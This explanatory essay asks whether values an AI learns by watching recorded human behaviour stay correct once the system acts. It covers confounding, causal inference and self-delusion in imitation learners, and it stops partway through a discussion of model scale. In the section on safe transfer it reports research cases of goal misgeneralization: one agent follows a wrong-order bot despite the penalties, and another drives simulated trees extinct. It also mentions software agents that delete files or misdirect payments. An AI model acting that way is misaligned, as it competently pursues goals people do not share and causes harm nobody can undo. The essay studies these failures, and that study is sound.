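# Can values learned by passive observation transfer safely to an acting agent?

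## What does it mean to learn values by watching, and why might it fail in action?

Value learning is the part of AI research that tries to get machines to learn what people want, mostly from their behaviour, so that nobody has to write it all down in advance. Stuart Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, and proposes that machines use human behaviour as their main source of information about human preferences.

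In the simplest setup, passive observation, a system learns values from a record of what others did and what followed. It neither acts nor chooses what goes into the record. When it is later put to work, perhaps steering a robot arm, sending messages or recommending medicines, its own actions affect which situations it meets. It is an open question whether the values it learned by watching stay correct after that change, and there are reasons to worry that they may not.

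### Why let a system watch before it acts

There are plenty of records to learn from. Developers train the biggest AI models on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). Records of physical activity used to be much scarcer, but *HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026) contains one million hours of video of people handling objects, using tools and moving about. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) reports on men and women who earn money by filming their own housework. Recordings of robots at work remain expensive and hard to gather in bulk, which is the reason *EgoVerse* (2026) gives for pooling 1,362 hours of human demonstrations across laboratories.

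Deng and Zhou also tried to measure how far watching can substitute for acting. A model trained on 1,000 hours of first-person human video matched or slightly beat one trained on 100 hours of real-robot data on validation loss, the model's error on data held back from training. This is encouraging for learning from video, but it does not show how a robot performs once its own movements affect what it faces next.

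The other reason is safety. A system with no means of acting can do less harm while its values are still uncertain. Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in medicine this could be prohibitively dangerous: no hospital would let a half-trained system treat patients. The hospital does have the treatment histories of past patients, with the choices their doctors made, and a system can study those without touching anyone. (Less harm is not quite none, since people read predictions and act on them. But a doctor can ignore a bad suggestion on a screen.)

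Both are good reasons to begin by watching. Neither gives any ground for thinking that the lessons will hold afterwards.

### The vocabulary

Most of the theory describes an agent whose actions move the world from one state to another. A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions, such as "take an umbrella if the sky is dark". Researchers write it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. The *dynamics*, T(s′|s,a), are the rule by which actions change the state. For example, milk left on a high flame boils over. A *reward function*, r(s,a), gives numerical scores that represent what someone wants, so a hot dinner at seven scores higher than a cold one at nine.

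There are several ways to train an agent from a record of behaviour. *Learning from Observation*, a survey of the field by Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), explains that *behaviour cloning* trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's actions. A machine trained this way on recordings of breakfast reaches for the butter when the toast pops up because the person did. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour, then computes its own policy for that reward. For example, someone who walks past two bakeries to queue at a third presumably prefers the bread there.

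*Offline reinforcement learning* uses a fixed dataset that includes rewards to find the best policy it can without trying anything out. Levine and colleagues describe a cooking robot with past experience of a soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. The robot could probably work out how to make a soup with onions and carrots from that data alone.

Inferring a reward takes more effort than copying a policy, and the usual argument for doing it is that policies transfer poorly to new environments. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that even a slight change in the environment is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward behind it still applies. For example, a person who moves house has to relearn where the kettle is but still wants tea. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse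 Reinforcement Learning*, accept this in principle but add that demonstrations from one fixed environment leave the reward ambiguous, and that a reward learned there transfers only to environments that are similar in the relevant ways.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in the training data and those a system encounters in use. A driver who learned in a dry summer experiences it on the first icy morning. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on teaching robots what people intend, notes that standard methods for learning rewards assume no such shift. In unfamiliar states, the learned reward may assign arbitrary or misleading scores.

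A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate though neither affects the other. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use the example of a lawn sprinkler. The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much rain falls. A year of records may show little rain in the weeks of heavy sprinkling, and someone who mistook this correlation for causation might run the sprinkler to prevent rain. Switching the sprinkler on by hand is an *intervention*, written do(x), which sets a variable from outside its usual causes, so the season no longer affects it. The chance of rain given that the sprinkler happens to be on differs from the chance of rain given do(sprinkler on), which equals the overall chance of rain. An agent that acts is constantly intervening. *Causal confusion* means relying on a feature that only accompanies the true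 cause, such as the smile that goes with happiness or the dashboard light that goes with braking.

### What people do, what they want, and what actions bring about

It is easy to confuse what people do with what they want. A watcher can observe people's actions but has to infer their wants, because actions also depend on beliefs. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) imagines a man called Ben who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have picked up the wrong can. Habits and errors cause the same problem on a larger scale. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that a system trained on behaviour may treat human irrationality as part of human values and then optimise for it.

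Watching is sometimes enough to learn dynamics, meaning what actions bring about. *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents* (Lansdell, 2020) gives the example of a broom that slips and hits a light switch, turning on the light. Anyone who sees this can infer that pressing the switch would also work. Lansdell tested this ability in a small simulation. An agent watched a white block bounce around a room with three buttons, one of which opened a door. The agent then controlled its own block, with too few moves to try every button, and on most trials it went to the right button and out through the door. But it needed about two hundred thousand training trials, in which it acted and collected rewards, before it could make such good use of watching.

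A household example shows how the three differ. Ana washes clothes twice a week. She hangs wool jumpers on a rack and puts everything else in the tumble dryer, because she wants her clothes dry by morning and knows that the dryer shrinks wool. A robot has watched her for a year and now does the drying.

Suppose first that the robot is right about Ana's wishes and about the dryer, but wrong about what people in the house do. It predicts that someone will have taken the jumpers out of the basket before it arrives. Ana always does this, but her son, who does the washing on Sundays, leaves them in. The robot loads the basket into the dryer and a jumper shrinks.

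Now suppose the robot predicts everyone's behaviour correctly and knows that the dryer shrinks wool, but is wrong about why Ana uses the rack. It thinks she hangs jumpers up to keep fluff out of the machine and doesn't mind what size they are. Every wash in the record is consistent with this. One day the robot finds a mesh bag that catches fluff, so it puts a jumper in the dryer inside the bag, and the jumper shrinks.

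It may also be right about what Ana does and what she wants, and wrong only about the washing machine. For example, it might wrongly estimate that the gentle cycle is too cool to shrink wool. Nobody in the house has ever washed wool on that cycle, so the record contains no evidence against the estimate.

The jumper comes out small each time, so someone who sees only the jumper cannot tell which mistake the robot made. The mistakes need very different fixes, and more footage of Sundays would help the first robot but not the other two.

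### The data come from someone else's choices

The year of recordings contains no tumble-dried jumper because Ana knows what would happen. The central difficulty with learning from skilled people is that they avoid the accidents an inexperienced agent most needs to know about, so those accidents are missing from the record.

The record also depends on what Ana could perceive and do. She feels the cloth and reads the label, while a camera above the machine picks up little more than colour. Burnwal and colleagues note that cloning assumes the demonstrator and imitator have the same actions and dynamics, so a robot with a low top speed cannot learn to copy a fast one. Even two robots of the same make move differently if one has a low battery or is on a more slippery floor.

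The formula for a course of events makes the general point. Levine and colleagues write the probability of a whole sequence of states and actions as a product:

d₀(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · T(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · T(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

Here d₀ gives the probability of each starting state, and π is the human policy in the recordings. When the agent takes over, its own policy replaces the human one at every step. Even if the starting states and the dynamics T stay the same, every state after the first action can differ from anything in the data, because each one depends on the choices before it. The agent causes this shift through its own actions, unlike the driver, who does not cause the icy morning.

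Perfect copying would avoid this problem, but most learners can't copy perfectly, and often nobody wants them to, because people hope the system will do better than the people it watched. Levine and colleagues write that the whole point of offline reinforcement learning is to do something different from the pattern in the data, which means answering "what if" questions about actions nobody took.

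Better algorithms can only help so much with this. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds on what an observer can predict about an agent in a new environment from its past behaviour alone, assuming that a model of the world guides the agent. People's behaviour may also change. Russell remarks that a robot's presence affects what the human does, for instance when the human tries to teach it. Ana might also stop sorting the basket because the robot now does the laundry.

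How much this matters depends on how many outcomes the agent can influence. De Font-Reaulx observes that a system that picks the next song needs an accurate picture of only a very small part of what someone values. An agent with more influence needs to be right about the value of more outcomes, including many on which its owner has never shown a preference.

### What safe transfer means

Some of an agent's failures in a new setting are much more worrying than others. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order by following an expert bot that knew the order. The agent learned by reinforcement, with correct rewards throughout, so it was not purely a passive observer. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was an ordinary loss of performance, which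 matters but is usually easy to notice.

Then they restored the view and replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still navigated the obstacles skilfully, but it followed the new bot and kept incurring penalties, even though the penalties were among its inputs. It would have scored better by doing nothing. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: the agent keeps the capabilities that the intended task requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal. The robot with the mesh bag is a household example. The definition covers only behaviour, not whether the system represents a goal internally.

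Competence makes this kind of failure worse, because an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that if the reward used in planning has a systematic bias, a more accurate model of the dynamics may only help the system plan better towards the wrong goal. Fixing the first kind of failure can therefore make the second worse.

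Irreversible harm is a separate problem. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) recounts that reinforcement learning researchers have penalised agents for making states unreachable. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. As the agent gets good at chopping, it usually clears the whole forest. In the standard version, a few trees eventually return, and after a long barren stretch the agent learns to chop sustainably. In another version, the researchers let the regrowth rate fall to zero when no trees remained, and the agent still drove the trees permanently extinct. The agent overchopped in both versions, but the environment's dynamics determined whether the forest could recover.

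An agent can also cause irreversible harm without having a wrong goal, as the robot did when it misjudged the gentle cycle. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists software agents that delete files or send a payment to the wrong account while carrying out a reasonable request.

Values learned by watching transfer *safely* if, once the agent's own actions shape the situations it meets, it does not competently pursue a goal that people do not share and does no serious harm that nobody can undo. Clumsiness within those limits is tolerable. The definition specifies serious harm because ordinary acts such as cracking an egg are also irreversible, and the agent has to learn which losses count as serious as part of learning values. An agent that never acts would trivially meet both conditions, so the definition is useful only for an agent that also does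 useful work.

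## Can watching alone show what an action would cause?

In *Problems with learning values from observation*, a post on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, David Scott Krueger (2016) described how a system that only watches people could mistake a correlation for a cause. Krueger imagined a brain chemical, Utopamine, that makes people happy and, when they have enough of it, also makes them smile. A system that watches their faces to predict how happy they say they are will notice that smiling goes with happiness, and may conclude that smiling helps to cause it. Krueger worried that such a system couldn't test this by making someone smile and observing the result.

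For example, suppose Utopamine is high half the time and low the other half. Happiness averages 8 out of 10 when Utopamine is high and 4 when it is low. People smile with probability 0.9 when Utopamine is high and 0.1 when it is low, but smiling itself has no effect on happiness.

Nine in ten smiling people then have high Utopamine, so their average happiness is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6. Among people with straight faces, the proportions are reversed, so the average is 4.4. A watcher who records only faces and happiness sees a gap of 3.2 points and may conclude that smiling causes all of it.

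Now suppose a robot makes everyone smile, perhaps by holding up the corners of their mouths. Half of them still have high Utopamine, so average happiness is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, the same as before the robot arrived. In do-notation, average happiness is 7.6 given a smile but only 6 given do(smile).

### How adjustment removes the error

Some readers of the post replied that observation can reveal more than this. One considered a case where the watcher measures Utopamine as well as faces, and each variable has some random variation of its own. Happiness is then unrelated to smiling among people with the same level of Utopamine, but it still rises with Utopamine among people who are all smiling. A careful watcher could notice this and stop treating smiling as a cause of happiness.

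The calculation starts from the probability of any combination of Utopamine level c, smile s and happiness h:

P(c) · P(s|c) · P(h|s,c)

When the robot forces a smile, Utopamine no longer determines who smiles, so the middle factor drops out. Kaddour and colleagues call this rule truncated factorisation: delete the factor for whatever the action sets, and keep the rest. Adding up what remains over all levels of Utopamine gives the *adjustment formula*:

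P(h|do(s)) = Σ_c P(h|s,c) · P(c)

The ordinary probability of happiness given a smile uses the same sum with P(c|s) in place of P(c). It weights the two Utopamine levels by their frequency among smiling people, 0.9 and 0.1, whereas adjustment uses their frequency among everyone, 0.5 and 0.5. Smiling people average 8 if their Utopamine is high and 4 if it is low, so the watcher can calculate the correct adjusted average, 6, without making anyone smile.

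Keeping P(c) assumes that smiling does not change Utopamine. Keeping P(h|s,c) assumes that people who smile of their own accord are otherwise just like people at the same Utopamine level whom the robot forces to smile.

The first assumption could easily be false. Perhaps smiling releases Utopamine, which then makes people happy. All the measurements could look exactly the same, but forcing a smile would now work and would raise average happiness to 7.6. Adjusting for Utopamine would hide a real effect. It could also be that happiness releases Utopamine, which then makes people smile. In that case neither a forced smile nor an injection of Utopamine would make anyone happier. (The reader who proposed the adjustment thought that two causal stories would survive the data, but there are three.)

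### When adjustment fails

An ordinary camera cannot measure brain chemistry. If Utopamine is hidden, the watcher doesn't know P(c) or P(h|s,c) and cannot use the formula. A record of faces and happiness fits equally well with a world where only Utopamine affects happiness and a world where only smiling does. A forced smile leads to average happiness of 6 in the first world and 7.6 in the second. With a million more observations, the watcher would know the observed averages of 7.6 and 4.4 very precisely but still couldn't tell which world it was in.

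Measuring Utopamine does not help either if it never varies separately from smiling. Suppose people smile whenever it is high and never when it is low. The formula requires the average happiness of people who smile with low Utopamine, and there are no such people. If smiling has no effect on happiness, their average would be 4, and forcing everyone to smile would produce an overall average of 6. If smiling accounts for the whole difference in happiness, both averages would be 8. Having very few such people is also a problem. If one person in a thousand with low Utopamine smiles, 10,000 observations contain about five of them, and the answer depends heavily on those five.

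In Krueger's original example, people smile only when Utopamine exceeds 3 parts per million, and happiness rises linearly with its concentration. If everyone above that level smiles, smiling never varies at any given concentration, so the formula fails everywhere. But a watcher could compare people just below the threshold with people just above it. They have almost the same Utopamine, but only the second group smiles. If smiling made people happier, happiness would jump at 3 parts per million, and it doesn't. This inference assumes that the chemical's own effect has no jump at the same point that cancels the smile's, which seems fairly safe. The post's example is therefore easier to solve than the general problem it illustrates.

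### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, match them to seeing, doing and imagining. *Association* concerns what one observation suggests about another, such as how happy a smiling person is likely to be. *Intervention* concerns what an action would cause, such as how happy people would be if someone made them smile. A *counterfactual* concerns how a past case would have turned out if something had been different, such as whether a man who smiled and was happy would have been happy with a straight face.

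A passive record directly shows only associations. Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example in which mistaking an association for the effect of an action would be deadly. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. With a certain drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Nearly all resistant patients have high blood pressure, and none of the others do. Doctors usually give the drug to patients with high blood pressure and withhold it from the rest.

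In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. A system that learned from these figures might give everyone the drug, but survival would then be 25%, whereas it would be 40% if nobody took it. The drug looks good for everyone because the doctors chose well which patients to treat.

If the records include blood pressure, adjusting for it still gives the right answers, exactly 25% and 40%, even though nobody has measured resistance. It is enough to record what the doctors based their decisions on. The doctors in the example also depart from their rule one time in ten, for reasons unrelated to the patient. Otherwise no patient with normal blood pressure would have taken the drug, and there would be no data on how such patients respond to it. For a system that learns from people, this suggests recording what they could see when they chose, as well as what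 they did.

Counterfactuals are harder still, because even a perfect experiment may not determine them. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two worlds in which half of patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it, so a trial would find no effect in either world. But a patient who took the treatment and died would have died without it in the first world and lived without it in the second.

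Their main result, the *causal hierarchy theorem*, is that data from one level almost never settle all the questions at a higher level. It applies to causal models in which a rule sets each variable's value from other variables and from chance. "Almost never" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models has probability zero of being an exception.

Watching alone never shows what every possible action would cause, because for every causal model there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) contains the same result and describes it as a way of stating that correlation never implies causation without assumptions.

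The missing information can also be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models in which it grows with the square of the number of variables, even for an observer with infinite data. These models are a deliberate worst case, and less may be missing in everyday systems.

The theorem rules out inferring causes from data alone, but a watcher who adds some causal assumptions can often infer much more. Bareinboim and colleagues say in a footnote that the theorem is not a general impossibility result, and that some of the most celebrated work in the field is about when such inferences succeed.

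### Assumptions that make watching enough

Time order is the least demanding assumption. Effects do not come before their causes, so if Utopamine always rises a second before the smile, the smile did not release it. This rules out one of the three stories above, but it doesn't rule out hidden common causes. For example, a flash of lightning comes before thunder but does not cause it, because the same electrical discharge produces both.

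A watcher can sometimes tell which of two things causes the other without knowing which came first. Suppose people also smile at jokes, and jokes are equally common whether Utopamine is high or low. Among smiling people, those who have heard no joke are more likely to have high Utopamine, because something else must explain the smile. Two things that are unrelated in general but related among smiling people are probably both causes of smiling. This inference assumes that no coincidence in the numbers has hidden another connection.

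One of Krueger's readers asked whether anybody who saw a hammer drive a nail into a plank would call it mere correlation. Nobody would, but people who watch a hammer already know a great deal about solid objects and have probably hit things themselves. Another reader wondered whether a general preference for simple explanations would solve the problem. It might help, but it can also mislead. If Utopamine is hidden, "smiling makes people happy" is simpler than an explanation involving an unseen chemical.

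A much stronger assumption is that the record includes every confounder of the action and the outcome. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, notes that the observed and interventional probabilities are then equal. An ordinary predictive model can therefore learn what actions cause from logged data, provided the data cover the relevant situations and actions.

Madapathi tested this in simulated systems of 10 or 20 variables, where a planner used a learned model to reject unsafe actions. Madapathi scored violations from 0, for a planner with the true system, to 1, for a planner that assumed its actions changed nothing. On the smaller systems, a model designed to learn separate causal links scored 0.25 and the best ordinary model scored 0.31, a difference within the noise. When the planner had to set two variables at once, which never happened in training, the scores were 0.18 and 0.28.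 Causal structure seems to matter most for actions unlike those in the training data.

Records of human life seldom meet the assumption, because people act on things they know that a camera doesn't record. When an expert knows which of two boxes holds a prize, for example, opening a box looks like the cause of winning. A watcher usually can't check whether the assumption holds. Kaddour and colleagues warn that many causal assumptions can't be tested with the data at hand, and some can't be tested with any data.

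Song and Cai (forthcoming, 2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, work out what happens if the assumption is false. They consider the best possible predictor based on unlimited observational data. If a hidden variable affects both the action and the outcome, the predictor's average squared error under intervention is at least the squared gap between its prediction and the true average outcome. In the simplest case, this gap is the strength of the hidden variable's effect on the outcome multiplied by the predictor's error in inferring that variable from the action.

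In the smiling example, a watcher who sees a smile infers that Utopamine is high with probability 0.9. After a forced smile the true probability is 0.5, so the watcher is off by 0.4. High Utopamine adds 4 points of happiness, so the watcher predicts 7.6 when the true average is 6, an error of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The squared error is therefore at least 2.56, however long the watcher observes.

Song and Cai also ran a simulation in which they varied the strength of the hidden variable. The observational model's error rose from 0.043 at zero strength to 16.309 at full strength. A causal model's error stayed at about 0.040 throughout, but they had given it the true causal structure, so its success does not show that a passive observer could have found that structure. Their method for finding it relies on records of actions and the responses to them, and it cannot find a link if nobody ever takes the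 action that would reveal it.

Fortunately, the world sometimes performs the missing experiment. In a *natural experiment*, something unrelated to the outcome sets the variable of interest. Suppose a photographer at a train station asks everyone who passes to smile, and they all do. A watcher in the corner sees that average happiness is still 6. If smiling were worth the full 3.2 points, the average would have risen to 7.6. The watcher hasn't acted, but someone else has intervened on its behalf. (Madapathi's training data were generous in this way, since a random intervention occurred in about half of the time steps.)

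Natural experiments also depend on an assumption. The watcher has to know that the photographer's arrival is unrelated to how people feel. At a wedding, everyone smiles for the camera but is also unusually happy, so the watcher again couldn't tell whether smiling causes happiness.

### Two different mistakes

Another reader of the post was puzzled that Krueger had set out to discuss learning values but gave an example about a causal relationship. The objection is fair, because the system in the example tries to predict happiness and is mistaken about what causes it. Thinking that people want to smile, and that happiness tends to accompany smiling, would be a different mistake, one about values.

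Suppose a system has a perfect causal model, in which Utopamine causes both happiness and smiling, and smiling causes neither Utopamine nor happiness. The system tries to infer what people value from their choices, and observes them buying tickets to comedy shows. An evening of comedy raises everyone's Utopamine, so average happiness goes from 6 to 8 and the proportion of people smiling goes from 50% to 90%. People would buy tickets whether they wanted to be happy or to smile, so the purchase doesn't show which they value. The same is true of any choice that works by raising Utopamine.

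If the system learns to value smiling, it will hold up the corners of people's mouths instead of using comedy, because this makes 100% of them smile rather than 90%. Average happiness stays at 6, as the system's accurate causal model predicted.

Another system might rightly value happiness but wrongly believe that smiles cause it. When it holds up the same mouths, it predicts an average happiness of 7.6 but measures 6. This gives it a reason to revise its beliefs, though the people involved may have found the experiment unpleasant. The system that values smiling gets no such evidence of a mistake, because holding up mouths produces the result it predicted. A perfect causal model would therefore correct only the mistake about causes, not the one about values.

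Better prediction of people's behaviour does not necessarily help either. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Jacob Steinhardt (2018) discusses models that explain people's choices by a hidden variable meant to represent what they want. The variable may not represent this, even if it is called "the utility function". He imagines shoppers who prefer cold drinks on warm days, and a purchase record that omits the temperature. If another recorded feature correlates with warm weather, the model may treat it as a reason for wanting cold drinks. The model could then predict purchases well and still be wrong about the shoppers' preferences.

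*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, another LessWrong post, argues that human values show up only at a particular level of description, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. A system scored only on prediction has a reason to model people at a lower level. Its model might accurately describe Utopamine and facial muscles but contain nothing that corresponds to what anyone wants.

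Steinhardt suggests judging such models by how well they predict in many different situations, including ones that an intervention would create. This would catch the mistake about smiling if some of those situations forced people to choose between smiling and being happy. For example, a café might offer two otherwise identical jobs, one of which requires a constant smile. If people take that job only when it pays more, they probably do not value smiling for its own sake. But a record of people's lives may contain few choices like this, and even unlimited choices can be consistent with more than one reward function.

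## Can a model trained only on records learn to treat its own actions as actions?

Records of skilled people show what they did but often leave out what they knew. This omission does little harm while a model only predicts, but it can mislead the model badly once it starts to choose. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with an example in which one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and each is equally likely to be the one with the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew.

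A model trained on these records predicts the expert as well as anyone could. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, it predicts a prize with probability 1 and is always right.

Now the model has to choose a box without any information about where the prize is. It follows its own prediction of what the expert would do, which means picking at random. If it picks box 1, it then predicts a prize with probability 1, as it did when the expert picked box 1. It would predict the same after picking box 2. The correct probability is 1/2 in both cases. Ortega and colleagues use the term *self-delusion* for this error, in which the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

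### Two ways to update on a choice

Write θ for the box that holds the prize and a for the box that somebody opens. When the model sees box 1 opened, Bayes' rule gives its new belief, or posterior, that the prize is there:

P(θ=1|a=1) = P(a=1|θ=1)·P(θ=1) / [P(a=1|θ=1)·P(θ=1) + P(a=1|θ=2)·P(θ=2)]
= (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The factor P(a=1|θ) describes the expert, who opens box 1 only if the prize is in it. A model that picks at random opens box 1 with some probability q wherever the prize is. Treating the choice as an intervention means using q in both places:

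P(θ=1|do(a=1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

The q cancels, so the choice carries no information about the boxes, and the model assigns a probability of 1/2 to getting a prize. This is the same correction as adjusting for Utopamine in the smiling example.

The model can still learn from the results of its action. If it opens box 1 and finds a frog, the second rule correctly implies that the prize is in box 2. The first rule gives 0/0, because no expert in the records found a frog.

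The same thing happens when the expert is fallible. Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent that imitates an expert on five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The agent is given these figures but not told which machine is best.

Suppose the agent happens to play machine 3 and loses. The loss alone cuts the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third. But an expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best as if another machine were. An agent that treats its own play like an expert's therefore also multiplies the odds by six, so they end up twice as high as before it played.

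In one run, an agent that updated this way played a wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. A second run also settled on a wrong machine, and a third found the best one. In three other runs, the agent treated its plays as interventions. It tried more machines early on and played the best one in eight or nine of the last ten rounds of each run. These six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

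### Why the records do not contain the correction

To use the second rule for its own choices, the model must know what causes what, so telling it to use the rule is not enough. Suppose a stagehand waits until someone reaches for a box and then slips the prize into it. The records would look the same, but a random choice would now win every time, and the model would be right to predict a prize with certainty. Ortega and colleagues make this point formally by reversing the order of the two variables.

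They also describe a way to train the model to make this correction. During training, the model picks a box, and then an expert who knows where the prize is reveals which one they would have opened. Training moves the model's prediction towards the expert's answer, but the episode continues from the model's own choice. Since those choices carry no information about the prize, the model learns not to treat them as evidence of where it is.

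The method needs an expert who can respond during training. With records alone, it fails once the model's choice differs from the recorded one, because the record doesn't show what would have happened after the model's choice. Switching to another record that begins with that choice doesn't help, since the prize may have been in a different box in that record. The problem remains even if the records contain every possible sequence of events. Ortega and colleagues left it open, and several of the later methods that *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reviews still rely on a demonstrator who responds during training, or on a simulator.

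Recording whatever the expert relied on removes the problem, as in the example of the doctors and the drug. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be small for language models when a conversation makes clear what the writer knows, and potentially large when it doesn't.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a language model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then continues from a text that names Maxwell as the author. People who name a paper's author in writing have usually checked, so the model may treat its guess as a fact and build on it.

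### The argument against relying on scale

Some alignment researchers have argued that this is one case of a general weakness in large models trained on fixed datasets. In their example, people in shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time when it is sunny and 25% of the time when it isn't, but the records leave out the weather.

In this example, 90% of people in shorts buy ice cream when they are out in sunshine, and 25% do otherwise. In a town where 80% of the people in shorts are out in sunshine, 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 25% = 77% of them buy ice cream. In a cloudier town where only 20% of them are in sunshine, 38% do. A model trained on equal numbers of people in shorts from both towns, without being told which town each person is from, predicts 57.5% for both, which is wrong in each. More data of the same kind would only reduce the uncertainty around that estimate.

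Labelling each record with its town would fix the predictions, but a shopkeeper still couldn't learn from them what would happen if he handed out free shorts to sell more ice cream. Shorts don't make the weather sunnier, and they may even reduce sales slightly by keeping people cool.

The argument also notes that developers train these models to predict and then use them to act. An agent that hands out shorts breaks the link between shorts and sunshine, as the robot did with smiles and Utopamine. The proponents thought this was worse for alignment than for capability, because a system might be highly competent while its idea of what people want is still based on something that merely correlated with it in the data.

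One reply is that text contains much more than correlations. People write up experiments, explain why one thing led to another and warn each other about hidden causes. Educated adults learn most of what they know about science from reading. Defenders of the argument answer that people, unlike the model, have also spent years handling things themselves. But that experience probably does little to help people reason about hidden common causes, which educated adults still get wrong.

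A big enough model might also work out the hidden causes for itself. For example, sunscreen, shorts, ice cream and cancelled picnics are easier to predict together if the model infers that weather affects them all. The objection is that a model can form this hypothesis but can't confirm it without labels or interventions. The causal hierarchy theorem supports that objection in general, though in practice a lot of text mentions the weather explicitly.

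The last objection concerns later training, in which a model acts and receives feedback. The proponents themselves called this the most important and uncertain point. They worried that further predictive training would replace a model's old correlations with new ones, and that an agent could do serious damage before its training caught up with the changes it had caused.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

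Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) provide good evidence on the first of these disputes in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They tested whether a system could learn to experiment as a scientist does by reading about old experiments. They built small worlds of five variables, A to E, with new causal links in every episode. An expert first intervened on each variable in turn to see what it affected. The expert then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used the results to choose the best action. The agent learned by behaviour cloning on records of both stages.

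In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly. The agent then acted in worlds where D was the main influence on E. It ran its own experiments, discovered the new link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones more often than simpler strategies did, such as repeating whichever action had previously given the highest value.

A larger version had ten variables, but only five mattered in each episode, and a cue showed which five. The agent learned to experiment only on those five, even when it had never seen an expert investigate that combination.

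Performance fell sharply when the researchers replaced the agent's test-time experiments with a period of pure watching. The agent also did worse when its training records were less varied. The original training set had 1,277 different causal structures. With 428, the agent coped less well with new links, and with 195 it did poorly.

This is consistent with the prize-or-frog result because the two experts differ in what they know. The expert with the boxes has information the model lacks, so a model that copies this expert has to act as though it had that information too. Lampinen's expert starts out knowing as little as the agent, and the record contains everything that guides its later choices, so the agent can copy it without pretending to know anything. Records of people finding things out may therefore be safer to imitate than records of people who already know them.

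Explanations helped too. In another set of tasks, the rewarded object was the only one of its colour, its shape and its texture, so the rewards could not show which feature mattered. The agents were later tested with the unique colour, shape and texture on different objects. Those that had also learned to predict explanations about shape chose the uniquely shaped object, and those trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. This is encouraging for learning values. Ana's laundry records are consistent with her wanting to keep fluff out of the machine, but a remark that the dryer ruins wool would show that she wants to protect the wool.

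Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. It played a written game in which it could change an object's colour, shape or texture and see whether choosing that object earned a reward. In the four example games it read beforehand, only two of the three features mattered. It could still discover and use the third, provided the examples included explanations or worked reasoning. The researchers had picked the best of ten sets of examples for each condition, so the result is better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical.

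These worlds were tiny, and experimenting in them was harmless. A household robot using the same strategy might shrink a jumper to find out what the dryer does. Knowing how to experiment is useful, but a safe agent must also learn which experiments to avoid without having to run them first.

### Does size help?

The evidence on larger models is mixed. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave language models a choice of ten buttons and a history in which one button appeared repeatedly, regardless of its reward. A model with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, compared with 14% for a model with 27 billion. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the copying comes from supervised pretraining, since agents trained by behaviour cloning do something similar. The larger model mostly avoided copying, but it still settled too early on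 whichever button had given the best rewards so far.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a related fault that increasing model size did not fix. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. A single step is easy, but models made more mistakes as the turns went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share were wrong.

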